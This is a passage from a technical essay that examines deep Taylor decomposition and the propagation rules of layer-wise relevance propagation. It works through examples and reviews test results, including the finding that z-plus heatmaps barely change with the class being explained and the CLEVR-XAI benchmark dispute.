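$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - a_i y, \qquad a_i = \frac{\text{cov}(x_i, y)}{\text{var}(y)}$$

This solves their earlier two-input example, in which the second input contains only distractor. If signal and distractor vary independently, only the first input covaries with the output, so $a = (1, 0)$ and the root is exactly the distractor.

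ReLUs complicate this because the weights only have to cancel the distractor when the neuron is active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore developed a two-component version, which estimates separate directions for active and inactive neurons. PatternAttribution uses the active direction and passes relevance down by

$$R_i = \sum_j a_{ij} w_{ij} R_j, \qquad \sum_i a_{ij} w_{ij} = 1$$

This is the search-direction formula with the learned direction $a$.

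They tested it on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. They learned the directions from half of the training images, fitted the regressions on the other half, and measured the scores on 50,000 validation images. Learning the directions took three to four hours on four GPUs. The weight vector, the direction behind the w-squared rule, removed some of the correlation in the first layer but was little better than a random direction in higher layers. Both learned versions did much better. They were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component version was best in the fully connected layers.

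This comparison favours the learned directions because the researchers derived them from the same criterion it uses, so it mainly shows that the directions also work for new images. In a more independent test, the researchers divided each image into 9 × 9 pixel patches, replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how quickly the network lost confidence in its original class. The two-component version caused the fastest drop by a large margin. The z rule came next, slightly ahead of the w-squared rule. The simple covariance version was worse than both but better than a random order.

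The covariance version had removed much more correlation than the w-squared rule, so finding a better root for each neuron by this criterion does not guarantee a better heatmap. The reason may be the fully connected layers, where Kindermans and colleagues found that considerable correlation remained. They also acknowledge that their criterion has more than one solution.

PatternAttribution also drops some of the original requirements. Like the w-squared rule, it gives each input of a neuron a fixed share of the relevance. It can therefore assign relevance to a hidden neuron with zero activation, which requires a root point where that neuron's activation is negative. If an input's weight and learned direction have opposite signs, its share is negative, and the heatmap may contain negative values. The method relies on how inputs vary in the data instead of on which inputs are possible.

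### Invariance to shifted inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) call the reference point a hyperparameter, a setting that the user must choose. They propose the further condition that this choice should keep the heatmap the same when a constant is added to every input and the first layer's biases are adjusted to compensate.

One test compared two networks for handwritten digits that differed only in their biases, which were adjusted so that one network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. DTD with the z rule produced different heatmaps for the two networks, while DTD with PatternAttribution's root produced the same heatmaps for both. Another test added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases. The checkerboard appeared in the z rule's heatmaps, although it did not affect the network's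 predictions. It did not appear in PatternAttribution's heatmaps, because adding a constant to an input does not change its covariance with the output.

This is a good argument against the z rule for pixels, but several other rules also satisfy the condition, including the w-squared rule, the z-B rule if the bounds shift too, and even the uniform rule.

### Optimized root points

More recent work treats the choice of root as an optimization problem. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (ACM Multimedia, 2024) starts from the finding that DTD's roots can lie outside the region where the network is linear. The researchers relate ideal roots to the propagated relevances, train a general method for inferring roots by gradient descent, and select the final root under constraints. They report significantly better explanations for a range of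 classifiers.

Each root corresponds to exactly one split of a neuron's relevance among its inputs, so learning the root amounts to learning the propagation rule. Constraints can keep the expansion valid, but many roots may satisfy them. The justification then depends on what the training optimizes and whether that measures a good explanation. Better results would be a reason to use the method, but a different one from Taylor's theorem.

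Other researchers leave the position of the root to the user. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) applies DTD to classifiers that compare a data point with stored examples, such as support vector machines. It rewrites them as small neural networks and approximates the relevances by treating some factors as constant. It then places the reference point on a line segment, and the user sets its position with a parameter between 0 and 1.

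*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) changes the network instead of the root. It rewrites the network with non-negative weights and then propagates relevance with a setting of the gamma rule that is equivalent to the z rule. With non-negative weights and activations, the z and z-plus rules are identical, because there are no inhibitory inputs for them to disagree about. The inhibition has to reappear elsewhere, however. For example, one can write the example neuron as

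$$\max(2x_1 + x_3,\ x_2 + 0.5) - (x_2 + 0.5)$$

Both parts increase with their inputs, so inputs inhibit the output only through the subtraction. For the inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5), the parts are 2.5 and 1. Subtracting the second part's input scores from the first's gives (2, −0.5, 0.5), the same as gradient×input, with a further −0.5 for the bias. The disagreement about inhibitory inputs is then about how to rewrite the network and combine the parts.

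### Comparison with Shapley values

Sixt and Landgraf contrast DTD with Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- The scores sum to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a baseline.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference to the output get the same score.
- An input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- The scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores.

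DTD's consistency resembles the first axiom with an added condition on signs, but it does not imply the third. In the earlier network whose output reduced to $u_1$, the z-plus rule gave half of the relevance to an input that had no effect on the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that LRP relevances sum to the output by construction, but that some rules can give relevance to an input that has no influence on the output.

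The axioms would rule out such a score, but they do not determine the baseline from which one switches the inputs to their actual values. For the example neuron, the scores are (1.5, −0.25, 0.25) with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.25, 0.25) with a baseline of (0, 1, 0), where the inhibitory input is switched on. The inhibitory input's score changes sign even though the neuron's output is zero at both baselines.

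For a linear function, the Shapley value of input $i$ is $w_i$ times the difference between the input and its baseline value, which is the first-order Taylor term with the baseline in place of the root. The proof that every conservative split has a root therefore also shows that, for a linear function with nonzero weights, every such split equals the Shapley values for some baseline. Shapley values are unique only for a given baseline.

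Still, a baseline leaves less room for adjustment than DTD's roots, because it is one input for the whole network and the user can keep it the same for every image. For the one-layer MNIST network, with 400 hidden neurons and 1,568 input pixels, DTD may need up to 400 root points with 1,568 coordinates each, and they can change with every image. A baseline is also easier to inspect because it is an image, while most of the roots in a deep network are sets of hidden activations. Shapley values have a practical disadvantage, because calculating them exactly requires the output for every combination of inputs. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the usual approximations assume that the input features are independent, which neighbouring pixels rarely are.

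## Which rules came from the theory and which were fitted to it later

Every conservative split of a neuron's relevance has a root point, so someone could take an existing rule, calculate its root points and present the result as a derivation. Publication dates help show where this may have happened.

| Rule | First published | Connection to DTD |
|---|---|---|
| z (LRP-0), epsilon and alpha-beta | 2015, with LRP | DTD came later and recovered some of them |
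| w-squared and z-B | 2015, with DTD | results of the derivation |
| "Signal-take-all" rule for gates | 2017 | root point proposed in 2019 |
| Gamma | 2019 | published with a choice of root point |

A derivation can still support a rule that predates it if the derivation could have failed, or if it favours one version of the rule over others in use. The alpha-beta rule is a good test case because it has many versions.

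### The alpha-beta rule

Bach and colleagues' alpha-beta rule treats excitation and inhibition separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\, \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscript $+$ keeps a positive product and replaces a negative one with zero, and $-$ does the reverse. The condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ keeps the total relevance the same.

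For non-negative inputs, the setting $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule. Montavon and colleagues considered this kind of match a main result of their paper. They wrote that DTD leads to rules similar to LRP's, but with "specific instantiations of their hyperparameters, previously set heuristically".

People also used $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, which had worked well for CaffeNet. Take the example neuron with inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5), weights (2, −1, 1), bias −0.5 and relevance 1.5. Leaving the bias out of both denominators, this setting gives relevances of (2.4, −1.5, 0.6). They sum to 1.5, so they too have a root:

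$$\tilde{x} = (1 - 1.2,\ \ 0.5 - 1.5,\ \ 0.5 - 0.6) = (-0.2,\ -1,\ -0.1)$$

The weighted sum at this point is −0.4 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0, so the expansion is exact. However, ReLUs cannot output negative numbers, so the root is not admissible in a hidden layer.

For other inputs, the same setting has an admissible root. If the second input rises to 1.5, the activation falls to 0.5, the relevances are (0.8, −0.5, 0.2), and the root is (0.6, 1, 0.3). An admissible root exists whenever the activation is at most half the total excitation and no larger than the total inhibition. DTD therefore excludes $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ only if a rule must have an admissible root for every possible input. That requirement also excludes every other $\alpha$ above 1, because when a neuron has zero bias and almost no inhibition, its activation nearly equals its total excitation, and the rule would give each excitatory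 input more relevance than the product of its value and weight.

Samek and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a catalogue of LRP rules that records whether each has a DTD interpretation. Within the alpha-beta family, they count only $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ as having one, but they list the whole family as usable in convolutional layers.

DTD supported one setting here and excluded another, so it did more than justify existing practice. The exclusion comes from the input domain, though, not from Taylor's theorem.

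The catalogue also lists the flat rule, which gives every input of a neuron the same share, as having no DTD interpretation. Yet if inputs can be any real number and no weight is zero, the flat rule has an admissible root for every input, as the w-squared rule does, although only the w-squared root is the nearest one. The z-plus rule has a DTD interpretation even though its root is often not the nearest, so the catalogue's classifications don't follow a single criterion.

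### The rules that DTD produced

The evidence that a rule came from the theory is strongest for the w-squared and z-B rules, because Montavon and colleagues derived their formulas, which were not among LRP's existing rules.

The w-squared rule did have older relatives based on absolute weights. The derivation replaced absolute values with squares because it used ordinary Euclidean distance.

The z-B rule has no known similar predecessor. A person would also be unlikely to guess its formula, in which two bounds switch roles depending on the sign of the weight. The derivation left some choices open, but it gave users a new rule for pixels.

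### The gamma rule

The gamma rule gives excitatory inputs more influence without ignoring inhibitory ones. Samek and colleagues credit both the rule and its root-point interpretation to work that Montavon and others published in 2019, when DTD was already well known. The search direction is

$$v_i^{(j)} = \begin{cases} x_i\,(1 + \gamma) & \text{if } w_{ij} > 0 \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

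Inserting it into the search-direction formula gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the z rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z-plus rule.

For the example neuron and $\gamma = 1$, the direction is (2, 0.5, 1). Multiplying it by the weights gives 4, −0.5 and 1, which sum to 4.5, so the step length is 1.5/4.5 = 1/3. The root is

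$$\tilde{x} = \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3},\ \ \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{6},\ \ \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \left(\tfrac{1}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{6}\right)$$

and the relevances are about (1.33, −0.17, 0.33).

If the bias is zero or negative and the inputs are non-negative, the root is always admissible. The excitatory inputs reach zero before the inhibitory ones do. By then, no input has turned negative, and the neuron must have become inactive because nothing excites it.

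This derivation works for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so it does not tell the user which value to choose. Samek and colleagues add that the root is relatively close to the data point, which they say puts the explanation in a better context. The distance does fall as $\gamma$ rises:

| $\gamma$ | Relevances | Distance from data point to root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (z rule) | (1.5, −0.375, 0.375) | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | (1.43, −0.29, 0.36) | 0.85 |
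| 1 | (1.33, −0.17, 0.33) | 0.76 |
| unlimited (z-plus rule) | (1.2, 0, 0.3) | 0.67 |

This is not peculiar to the example. Let $P$ be the total excitation, $N$ the total inhibition, $A$ the sum of the squared excitatory inputs and $B$ the sum of the other squared inputs. For a neuron with activation $a$, the distance is

$$a\, \frac{\sqrt{A + B/(1+\gamma)^2}}{P - N/(1+\gamma)}$$

Raising $\gamma$ can only shrink the numerator and enlarge the denominator, so it moves the root closer. The gamma rule approaches the z-plus rule as $\gamma$ grows, so if a closer root were always better, everyone should use z-plus. Users may have good reasons to keep some negative relevance by choosing a moderate $\gamma$, but the closeness of the root doesn't justify that choice.

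### A reference point for the epsilon rule

The epsilon rule is older than DTD, and its interpretation as a Taylor expansion is less successful. In the version that Samek and colleagues use, the denominator contains the bias, so for an active neuron it equals the activation plus $\epsilon$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{x_j + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

They obtain this rule by shrinking all inputs to a fraction $\delta$ of their values:

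$$\tilde{x}_i = \delta x_i, \qquad \delta = \frac{\epsilon}{x_j + \epsilon}$$

Suppose the relevance is a constant $C$ times the activation. The first-order term for input $i$ is then

$$C w_{ij}\,(x_i - \delta x_i) = C w_{ij} x_i\, \frac{x_j}{x_j + \epsilon} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{x_j + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

as required. For the example neuron with $\epsilon = 1$, the fraction is 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the reference point is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The relevances are (1.2, −0.3, 0.3), which sum to 1.2. The missing 0.3 is the neuron's output at the reference point.

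This point is not a root if the neuron still outputs 0.3 there, although Samek and colleagues call it one. Montavon and colleagues' root condition was meant to eliminate the relevance that the epsilon rule loses.

A smaller $\epsilon$ causes a different problem. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.0625 and the weighted sum at the reference point is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375. The neuron is inactive there, so its slope is zero and the expansion assigns no relevance. In general, if the bias is negative, the reference point is in the active region only if $\epsilon$ is greater than the size of the bias. Users normally choose much smaller values. The default in RelevancePropagation.jl is $10^{-6}$, and Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in one of their experiments. At 0.001, a bias of −0.01 is enough to invalidate the expansion.

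They also say the rule is stable because its reference point is closer to the data point than LRP-0's, which they take to be the origin. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and an activation of 1.5, the reference point has moved less than a thousandth of the way from the origin to the data point. Such a small move cannot explain much of the stability, whereas adding a number to a denominator that might be close to zero clearly improves it.

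### Different rules for different layers

The 2015 version of DTD needed only two rules for a large image classifier, z-B for the pixels and z-plus for everything above. By the time of Samek and colleagues' account, the usual advice was to combine several rules. They give both practical and theoretical reasons:

| Rule | Recommended layers | Practical reason | Interpretation in terms of DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
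| LRP-0 | the very top | follows the function and its gradient closely, so it becomes noisy in deep networks | reference point at the origin, far from the data |
| Epsilon | fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions | removes relevance from weak or contradictory inputs | reference point somewhat closer |
| Gamma | lower convolutions | individual pixels' positive and negative effects are hard to separate | root at the neuron's threshold, relatively close |
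| w-squared or z-B | pixels | inputs can be negative | root unrestricted, or within the pixel range |

Samek and colleagues argue that LRP-0, epsilon and gamma suit layers whose inputs are ReLU activations, because these rules use reference points with no negative coordinates. That argument applies equally to every hidden layer, so it cannot be the reason for using LRP-0 at the top and gamma further down. Choosing rules by how close their reference points are to the actual activations doesn't explain the arrangement either, because the rule with the closest point would then be used in every layer.

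Practical reasons explain the choice of rule for each layer. The top of the network is relatively simple, so LRP-0 does little harm there. Many stacked convolutions make the gradient noisy, so a rule that favours positive contributions gives a smoother heatmap. Samek and colleagues write that they have "observed" that the epsilon rule works well in the upper layers. The documentation for RelevancePropagation.jl presents similar advice as custom, describing LRP-0 as "commonly used on upper layers" and epsilon as commonly used on middle layers.

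The recommendations also change with the task. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional network for classifying text. They found that $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ gave heatmaps that were not quite selective enough for ordinary image classifiers but worked very well for deciding which parts of a network to remove. The same setting also worked well for a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes, where they chose it because it had outperformed a combination of rules in an earlier quantitative comparison.

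All of these networks have hidden layers with non-negative activations, so a choice based on the input domain would have been the same for each. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ in every hidden layer, partly because this leaves no parameters to set. Users with an objective measure of explanation quality for their task can try combinations of rules and parameters and keep the best, which is sensible but makes choosing rules an ordinary tuning problem.

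The rule for pooling layers has also changed. For max-pooling, Samek and colleagues suggest the older winner-take-all rule instead of the proportional rule that came from the training-free relevance model.

### Gates in recurrent networks

The clearest case of a theory arriving after the rule involves long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences such as sentences. An LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes through. The rules for ReLU neurons do not say how to divide relevance between two factors of a product, and researchers proposed three answers:

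- Arras and colleagues (2017) gave all the relevance to the signal, since the gate acts like a connection weight.
- Ding and colleagues (2017) divided it in proportion to the two values.
- Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) gave half to each.

All three rules conserve relevance, at least when the proportional rule's denominator is not zero. Arras and colleagues later compared them in simulations and on language data, and the signal-take-all rule was clearly better on standard LSTMs. In 2019 they also gave the signal-take-all rule a DTD interpretation, which Samek and colleagues reproduce.

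Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the inputs to the gate and signal neurons. The relevance model is a constant times their product:

$$\hat{R} = C \cdot \text{sigm}(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s)$$

The gate uses the sigmoid function, which is always positive, so the product is zero only if $z_s = 0$. The nearest root therefore has the same $z_g$ and $z_s = 0$. Since $z_g$ does not change, the gate's first-order term is zero.

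This argument holds for any choice of root. The slope with respect to $z_g$ contains the factor $\tanh(z_s)$, which is zero at every root, so the gate receives no relevance at any of them. If we accept this relevance model and expand it in these variables, the theory rules out both the proportional and the half-and-half rule.

The expansion does not give the right total, however. Suppose $C = 1$, $z_g = 0$ and $z_s = 1$. The gate is 0.5 and the signal is about 0.76, so the relevance is about 0.38. The signal's first-order term is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is too large. For $z_s = 3$, the relevance is about 0.50 and the first-order term is 1.5, three times as much. Samek and colleagues note that the error is negligible only while the tanh function is close to linear. The signal-take-all rule avoids the error because it uses the expansion only to decide which input receives the relevance. It sets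 the amount by conservation, giving the signal exactly the relevance available.

Even the first part may not determine which rule to use, because Samek and colleagues mention that other rules for products can do better on LSTMs with a non-standard design.

### Autoencoders and attention

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* sets two conditions for a root in such networks, which amount to conservation and admissibility. The Taylor expansion gives the form of the rule and these conditions narrow the options, but many rules satisfy both conditions.

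Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to explain because they depend on attention. For each word, an attention layer computes a score for every word it may draw on, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the words' values using these weights. Explaining this step requires rules for both the softmax and the weighted average.

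The weighted average again contains products, but the argument from LSTM gates no longer gives a unique answer. Suppose two words have values of 2 and −1 and weights of 1/2 each, so that the average is 0.5. One root keeps the weights and sets both values to zero. Its first-order terms are 1 and −0.5, and all the relevance goes to the values. Another root keeps the values and changes the weights to 1/3 and 2/3, which also makes the average zero. Its terms are

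$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad -1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

and they sum to 0.5 as well, but now all the relevance goes to the weights. Both expansions are exact, and an attention layer could produce either root. Someone has to decide whether an explanation should cover what the attended words contributed or why the network attended to them.

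The softmax function has no root at all, because it never outputs a weight of exactly zero. One way around this is to use the slopes at the actual scores and multiply them by the scores themselves, as gradient×input does. Let $s_i$ be the scores, $a_i$ the weights and $R_i^{(a)}$ the relevances that the weights have received. If each of these relevances is a constant times the corresponding weight, the result is

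$$R_i = s_i \Big(R_i^{(a)} - a_i \sum_j R_j^{(a)}\Big)$$

For two scores of 1, the weights are 1/2 each. If only the first weight has relevance, say 1, the scores receive 0.5 and −0.5. These sum to zero, so the total relevance of 1 is lost. If both scores are 3, the weights are still 1/2 each, but the scores receive 1.5 and −1.5. A user could accept this behaviour, rescale the results or stop the propagation at the weights, but there is no root point to justify choosing one option over the others.

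Developers of LRP for transformers therefore need other evidence for their rules. *AttnLRP* (2024) claims that its variant outperforms other state-of-the-art methods in faithfulness (how well the heatmap reflects what the model uses) and computational efficiency. The variant can also explain neurons inside the attention module. The paper criticises methods based on attention weights for producing checkerboard patterns in the heatmaps of image transformers. These are good reasons to prefer a method, but they don't depend on the rules having any connection to Taylor's theorem.

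### Claims of trust

Reviews of LRP have often presented the theory as a reason to rely on all its rules. Holzinger and colleagues (2022), as quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, listed among LRP's main advantages "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". *layer wise relevance propagation*, a web page from a Fraunhofer HHI research group that develops explanation methods, more cautiously describes a "theoretical justification which can be rooted in Taylor decomposition".

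Neither statement distinguishes between rules. Someone who reads that LRP is trustworthy because of its theory may be looking at a heatmap made with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, for which the theory provides no generally admissible root, or with an epsilon rule whose reference points are in the inactive region. That claim is easier to defend for the z-B rule in a network's first layer, where the derivation at least guarantees non-negative shares and a root that is a possible image.

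Samek and colleagues call the theoretical foundation a strength because it lets users design "specific optimal rules" for different layers, but they do not define what these rules optimise. Earlier in the same account, they write that researchers still lack a commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation and of the axioms it should satisfy. Without such a definition, "optimal" can only mean that a rule suits the input domain or does well in some test.

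Sixt and Landgraf looked at several reviews and extensions of LRP and DTD published between 2016 and 2022 and found that none discussed the theoretical problems they raise. They think authors should be cautious about citing DTD as a source of reliability.

Holzinger and colleagues treated the theory as a reason to trust LRP as a whole. By 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* was calling for a justification of the rule used in each layer.

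## How the derived rules behave in tests

Some reviews claim that deep Taylor decomposition makes LRP trustworthy. If so, heatmaps from the derived rules should do well in tests whose results the formulas do not guarantee. Such tests can check whether the relevance falls on the right object, or whether the heatmap changes when the network's decision changes. Testing for conservation and positivity is uninformative, because the rules satisfy both by construction.

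### Derived and hand-tuned rules

When Montavon and colleagues compared DTD with hand-tuned LRP, DTD's heatmaps were more stable across networks, but the best LRP heatmaps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant areas. With other settings, LRP left some relevance on a distractor digit.

LRP with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ may have done better on irrelevant areas because it assigns both positive and negative relevance, which can cancel, as happened under the z rule in the earlier network whose output reduced to $u_1$. The z-plus rule assigns no negative relevance. Montavon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

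DTD produces similar heatmaps for different networks. This may mean that the method is robust, or that the heatmaps depend little on the differences between the networks. Later tests support the second interpretation.

### Changing the class or the last layer

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested whether heatmaps depend on the class they are supposed to explain. It used the z-plus rule on VGG-16 to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. After both heatmaps were scaled to the range 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was only 0.000371.

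They repeated the comparison on 200 ImageNet photographs, explaining the correct class and a random one. They measured similarity with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images. DTD and several related methods scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

A second test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back toward the first. This destroys the network's ability to classify, so an explanation of its decision should change. The same group of methods produced nearly the same heatmaps even after some of the convolutional layers had also been randomized.

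### Products of non-negative matrices

The cause is how relevance mixes as it moves down through the layers. For a given image, the z-plus rule divides relevance using only the weights and activations, so the class being explained affects only how relevance is distributed at the top of the network.

Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B with all of it on the second. The last column shows class A under a rule with shares of 150% and −50% instead.

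| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Class A with negative shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | (4.5, −3.5) |

With non-negative shares, each layer shrinks the difference between the classes to a fifth of its size, and after three layers the two heatmaps are almost the same. The difference doubles at each layer with the negative shares, which preserves the information about the class but can also amplify noise.

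Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix of shares. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The result is then the same pattern multiplied by a number, whatever the relevances at the top. Since the rule conserves relevance, that number is the class score. People usually normalize a heatmap before displaying it, which removes this remaining difference between classes.

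Sixt and colleagues prove this convergence for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that has a limit. They exclude limits with a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Two columns are orthogonal when the corresponding neurons pass their relevance to entirely separate neurons below. Convolutional layers come closer to this exception than fully connected ones because neurons at distant positions in the image have no inputs in common, so their convergence can be slower or only local.

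The theorem applies to infinitely many layers, so the speed of convergence in real networks had to be measured. Two random sets of relevances were put into an upper layer and propagated down, and the results were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 if both point in the same direction. For nearly all the methods in the group, the similarity reached at least 0.99 in the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the z-plus rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers.

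### The cost of positivity

DTD ensures positivity by making every share of relevance non-negative, which is also the main condition of the theorem. The w-squared and z-B rules meet this condition too. Positivity assumes that no evidence counts against the class, but this is often false in the last layer of a classifier. A dog's snout may raise the score for "dog" and lower the score for "cat", but the z-plus rule leaves out the second effect. The explanations for the two classes then differ only in which features support each class, and the mixing in the lower layers removes most of that information.

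Allowing some negative shares is not enough to prevent convergence. LRP with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also converged. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50. Sufficiently large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ prevent it but produce noisy heatmaps. The z rule does not converge, because it is equivalent to gradient×input.

The best evidence that negative relevance matters comes from DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference image. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but lets each contribute to the other as relevance passes down through the layers. It was the only modified propagation method to pass the tests. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, changing nothing else, DeepLIFT converged, as their theorem predicts.

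PatternAttribution, which did best in the patch-removal test by Kindermans and colleagues, also converged, but more slowly. A heatmap can therefore identify pixels that matter to a network without showing which class they support.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real photograph, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange explanation. Most pictures in the standard datasets contain only one class of object, so users rarely compare explanations for two classes. Local features may also be enough for some tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the signs affect the whole brain and little evidence conflicts.

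Some of DTD's developers had seen signs of it, though. Sixt and Landgraf quote the 2017 tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller, which recommends using few fully connected layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts the insensitivity and argues that the heatmaps represent the input information used in the decision, rather than a score for each input. It also mentions that such methods have helped people detect spurious correlations, so the heatmaps may still have practical value. But if the paper's interpretation is correct, the heatmaps do not divide the output among the pixels, which is what DTD was designed to do.

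### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark

A benchmark with known target objects gave a much more favourable result. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated pictures of geometric shapes and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that generates a picture records which pixels belong to the sphere, so the researchers could check whether the relevance fell there.

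They trained a relation network, which combines a convolutional network for the picture with an LSTM for the question. It answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. For the correct answers, they measured the heatmaps in two ways:

- **Mass accuracy** is the fraction of the total relevance that lies on the target object.
- **Rank accuracy** takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has pixels, and gives the fraction of them that lie on the object.

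| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus in the hidden layers, z-B for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

DTD recommends the combination in the first row, which had the highest mean of all the methods on both measures. It did equally well, with a mass accuracy of 0.87, on questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself.

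Arras and colleagues got these numbers by tuning every method on the benchmark itself and reporting its best variant. They also tried ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one score per pixel, and the best ones for mass accuracy squared the relevances. Squaring gives high scores extra weight, so 0.85 is not the fraction of the network's output that DTD assigned to the object.

Gradient×input was at a disadvantage because the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, which gave the grey background a positive value. Arras and colleagues expect that centring the values on zero would have improved its score. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between a baseline image and the actual one, also depended heavily on its baseline. Its mass accuracy was 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with a uniform image in the average colour.

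### The dispute over the benchmark

Arras and colleagues considered their result evidence against the 2019 finding. They said they could not confirm that convergence harmed explanations in their 12-layer network, and suggested that it may become a problem only in networks with very many layers. This explanation is unlikely, because Sixt and colleagues had measured nearly complete convergence in a six-layer network.

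Sixt and Landgraf looked for the effect directly in the relation network. They trained their own copy, which reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues reported for the full range of questions. They then compared each of 1,000 heatmaps made with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ with two others for the same picture. One explained a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and the other explained the correct answer to a different question.

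Most pixels' scores changed little when either the question or the answer was changed. But roughly ten times as many pixels changed by almost the full range from 0 to 1 when the question was changed as when the answer was. In the examples shown, a new question moved the relevance to other objects, while a different answer made no visible difference.

They attribute this to the structure of the network. Its convolutional part divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid. The network then forms all 64 × 64 pairs of grid positions and attaches the LSTM's representation of the question to each pair. Because the convolutional part and the LSTM are trained together, the question matches the features of the relevant object particularly well. This produces larger activations in the next layers, so the z-plus rule sends more relevance to that object. The question therefore changes the proportions in which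 the rule distributes relevance, while the choice of answer changes only the relevances at the top of the network.

Arras and colleagues had described much the same mechanism. They wrote that the question modulates the hidden layers, so different questions should produce different heatmaps. An ordinary image classifier processes all the important features in the same way until its final layer, so they were not surprised that heatmaps for different classes look alike. That may explain some of the similarity, but it does not explain why other methods produced clearly different heatmaps for two classes in the same network.

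Both results can therefore be correct. In the benchmark, the target is the tiny cyan sphere whether the network answers "metal" or "rubber", so a method can get a perfect score even if its heatmaps do not depend on the answer. This is acceptable for a user who only wants to know which part of the image the network used. But Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone changed a model so that it answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would not reveal the change.

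The test would be stronger with a comparison method. The same object is relevant to "cube" and to "sphere", so some similarity between the two heatmaps is reasonable, and the test did not measure how similar gradient×input's heatmaps would be in this network.

### Mixing rules across layers

The usual remedy is to restrict z-plus to part of the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used the z rule for the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutions. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the heatmaps then changed with the class, unlike those produced with z-plus in every layer.

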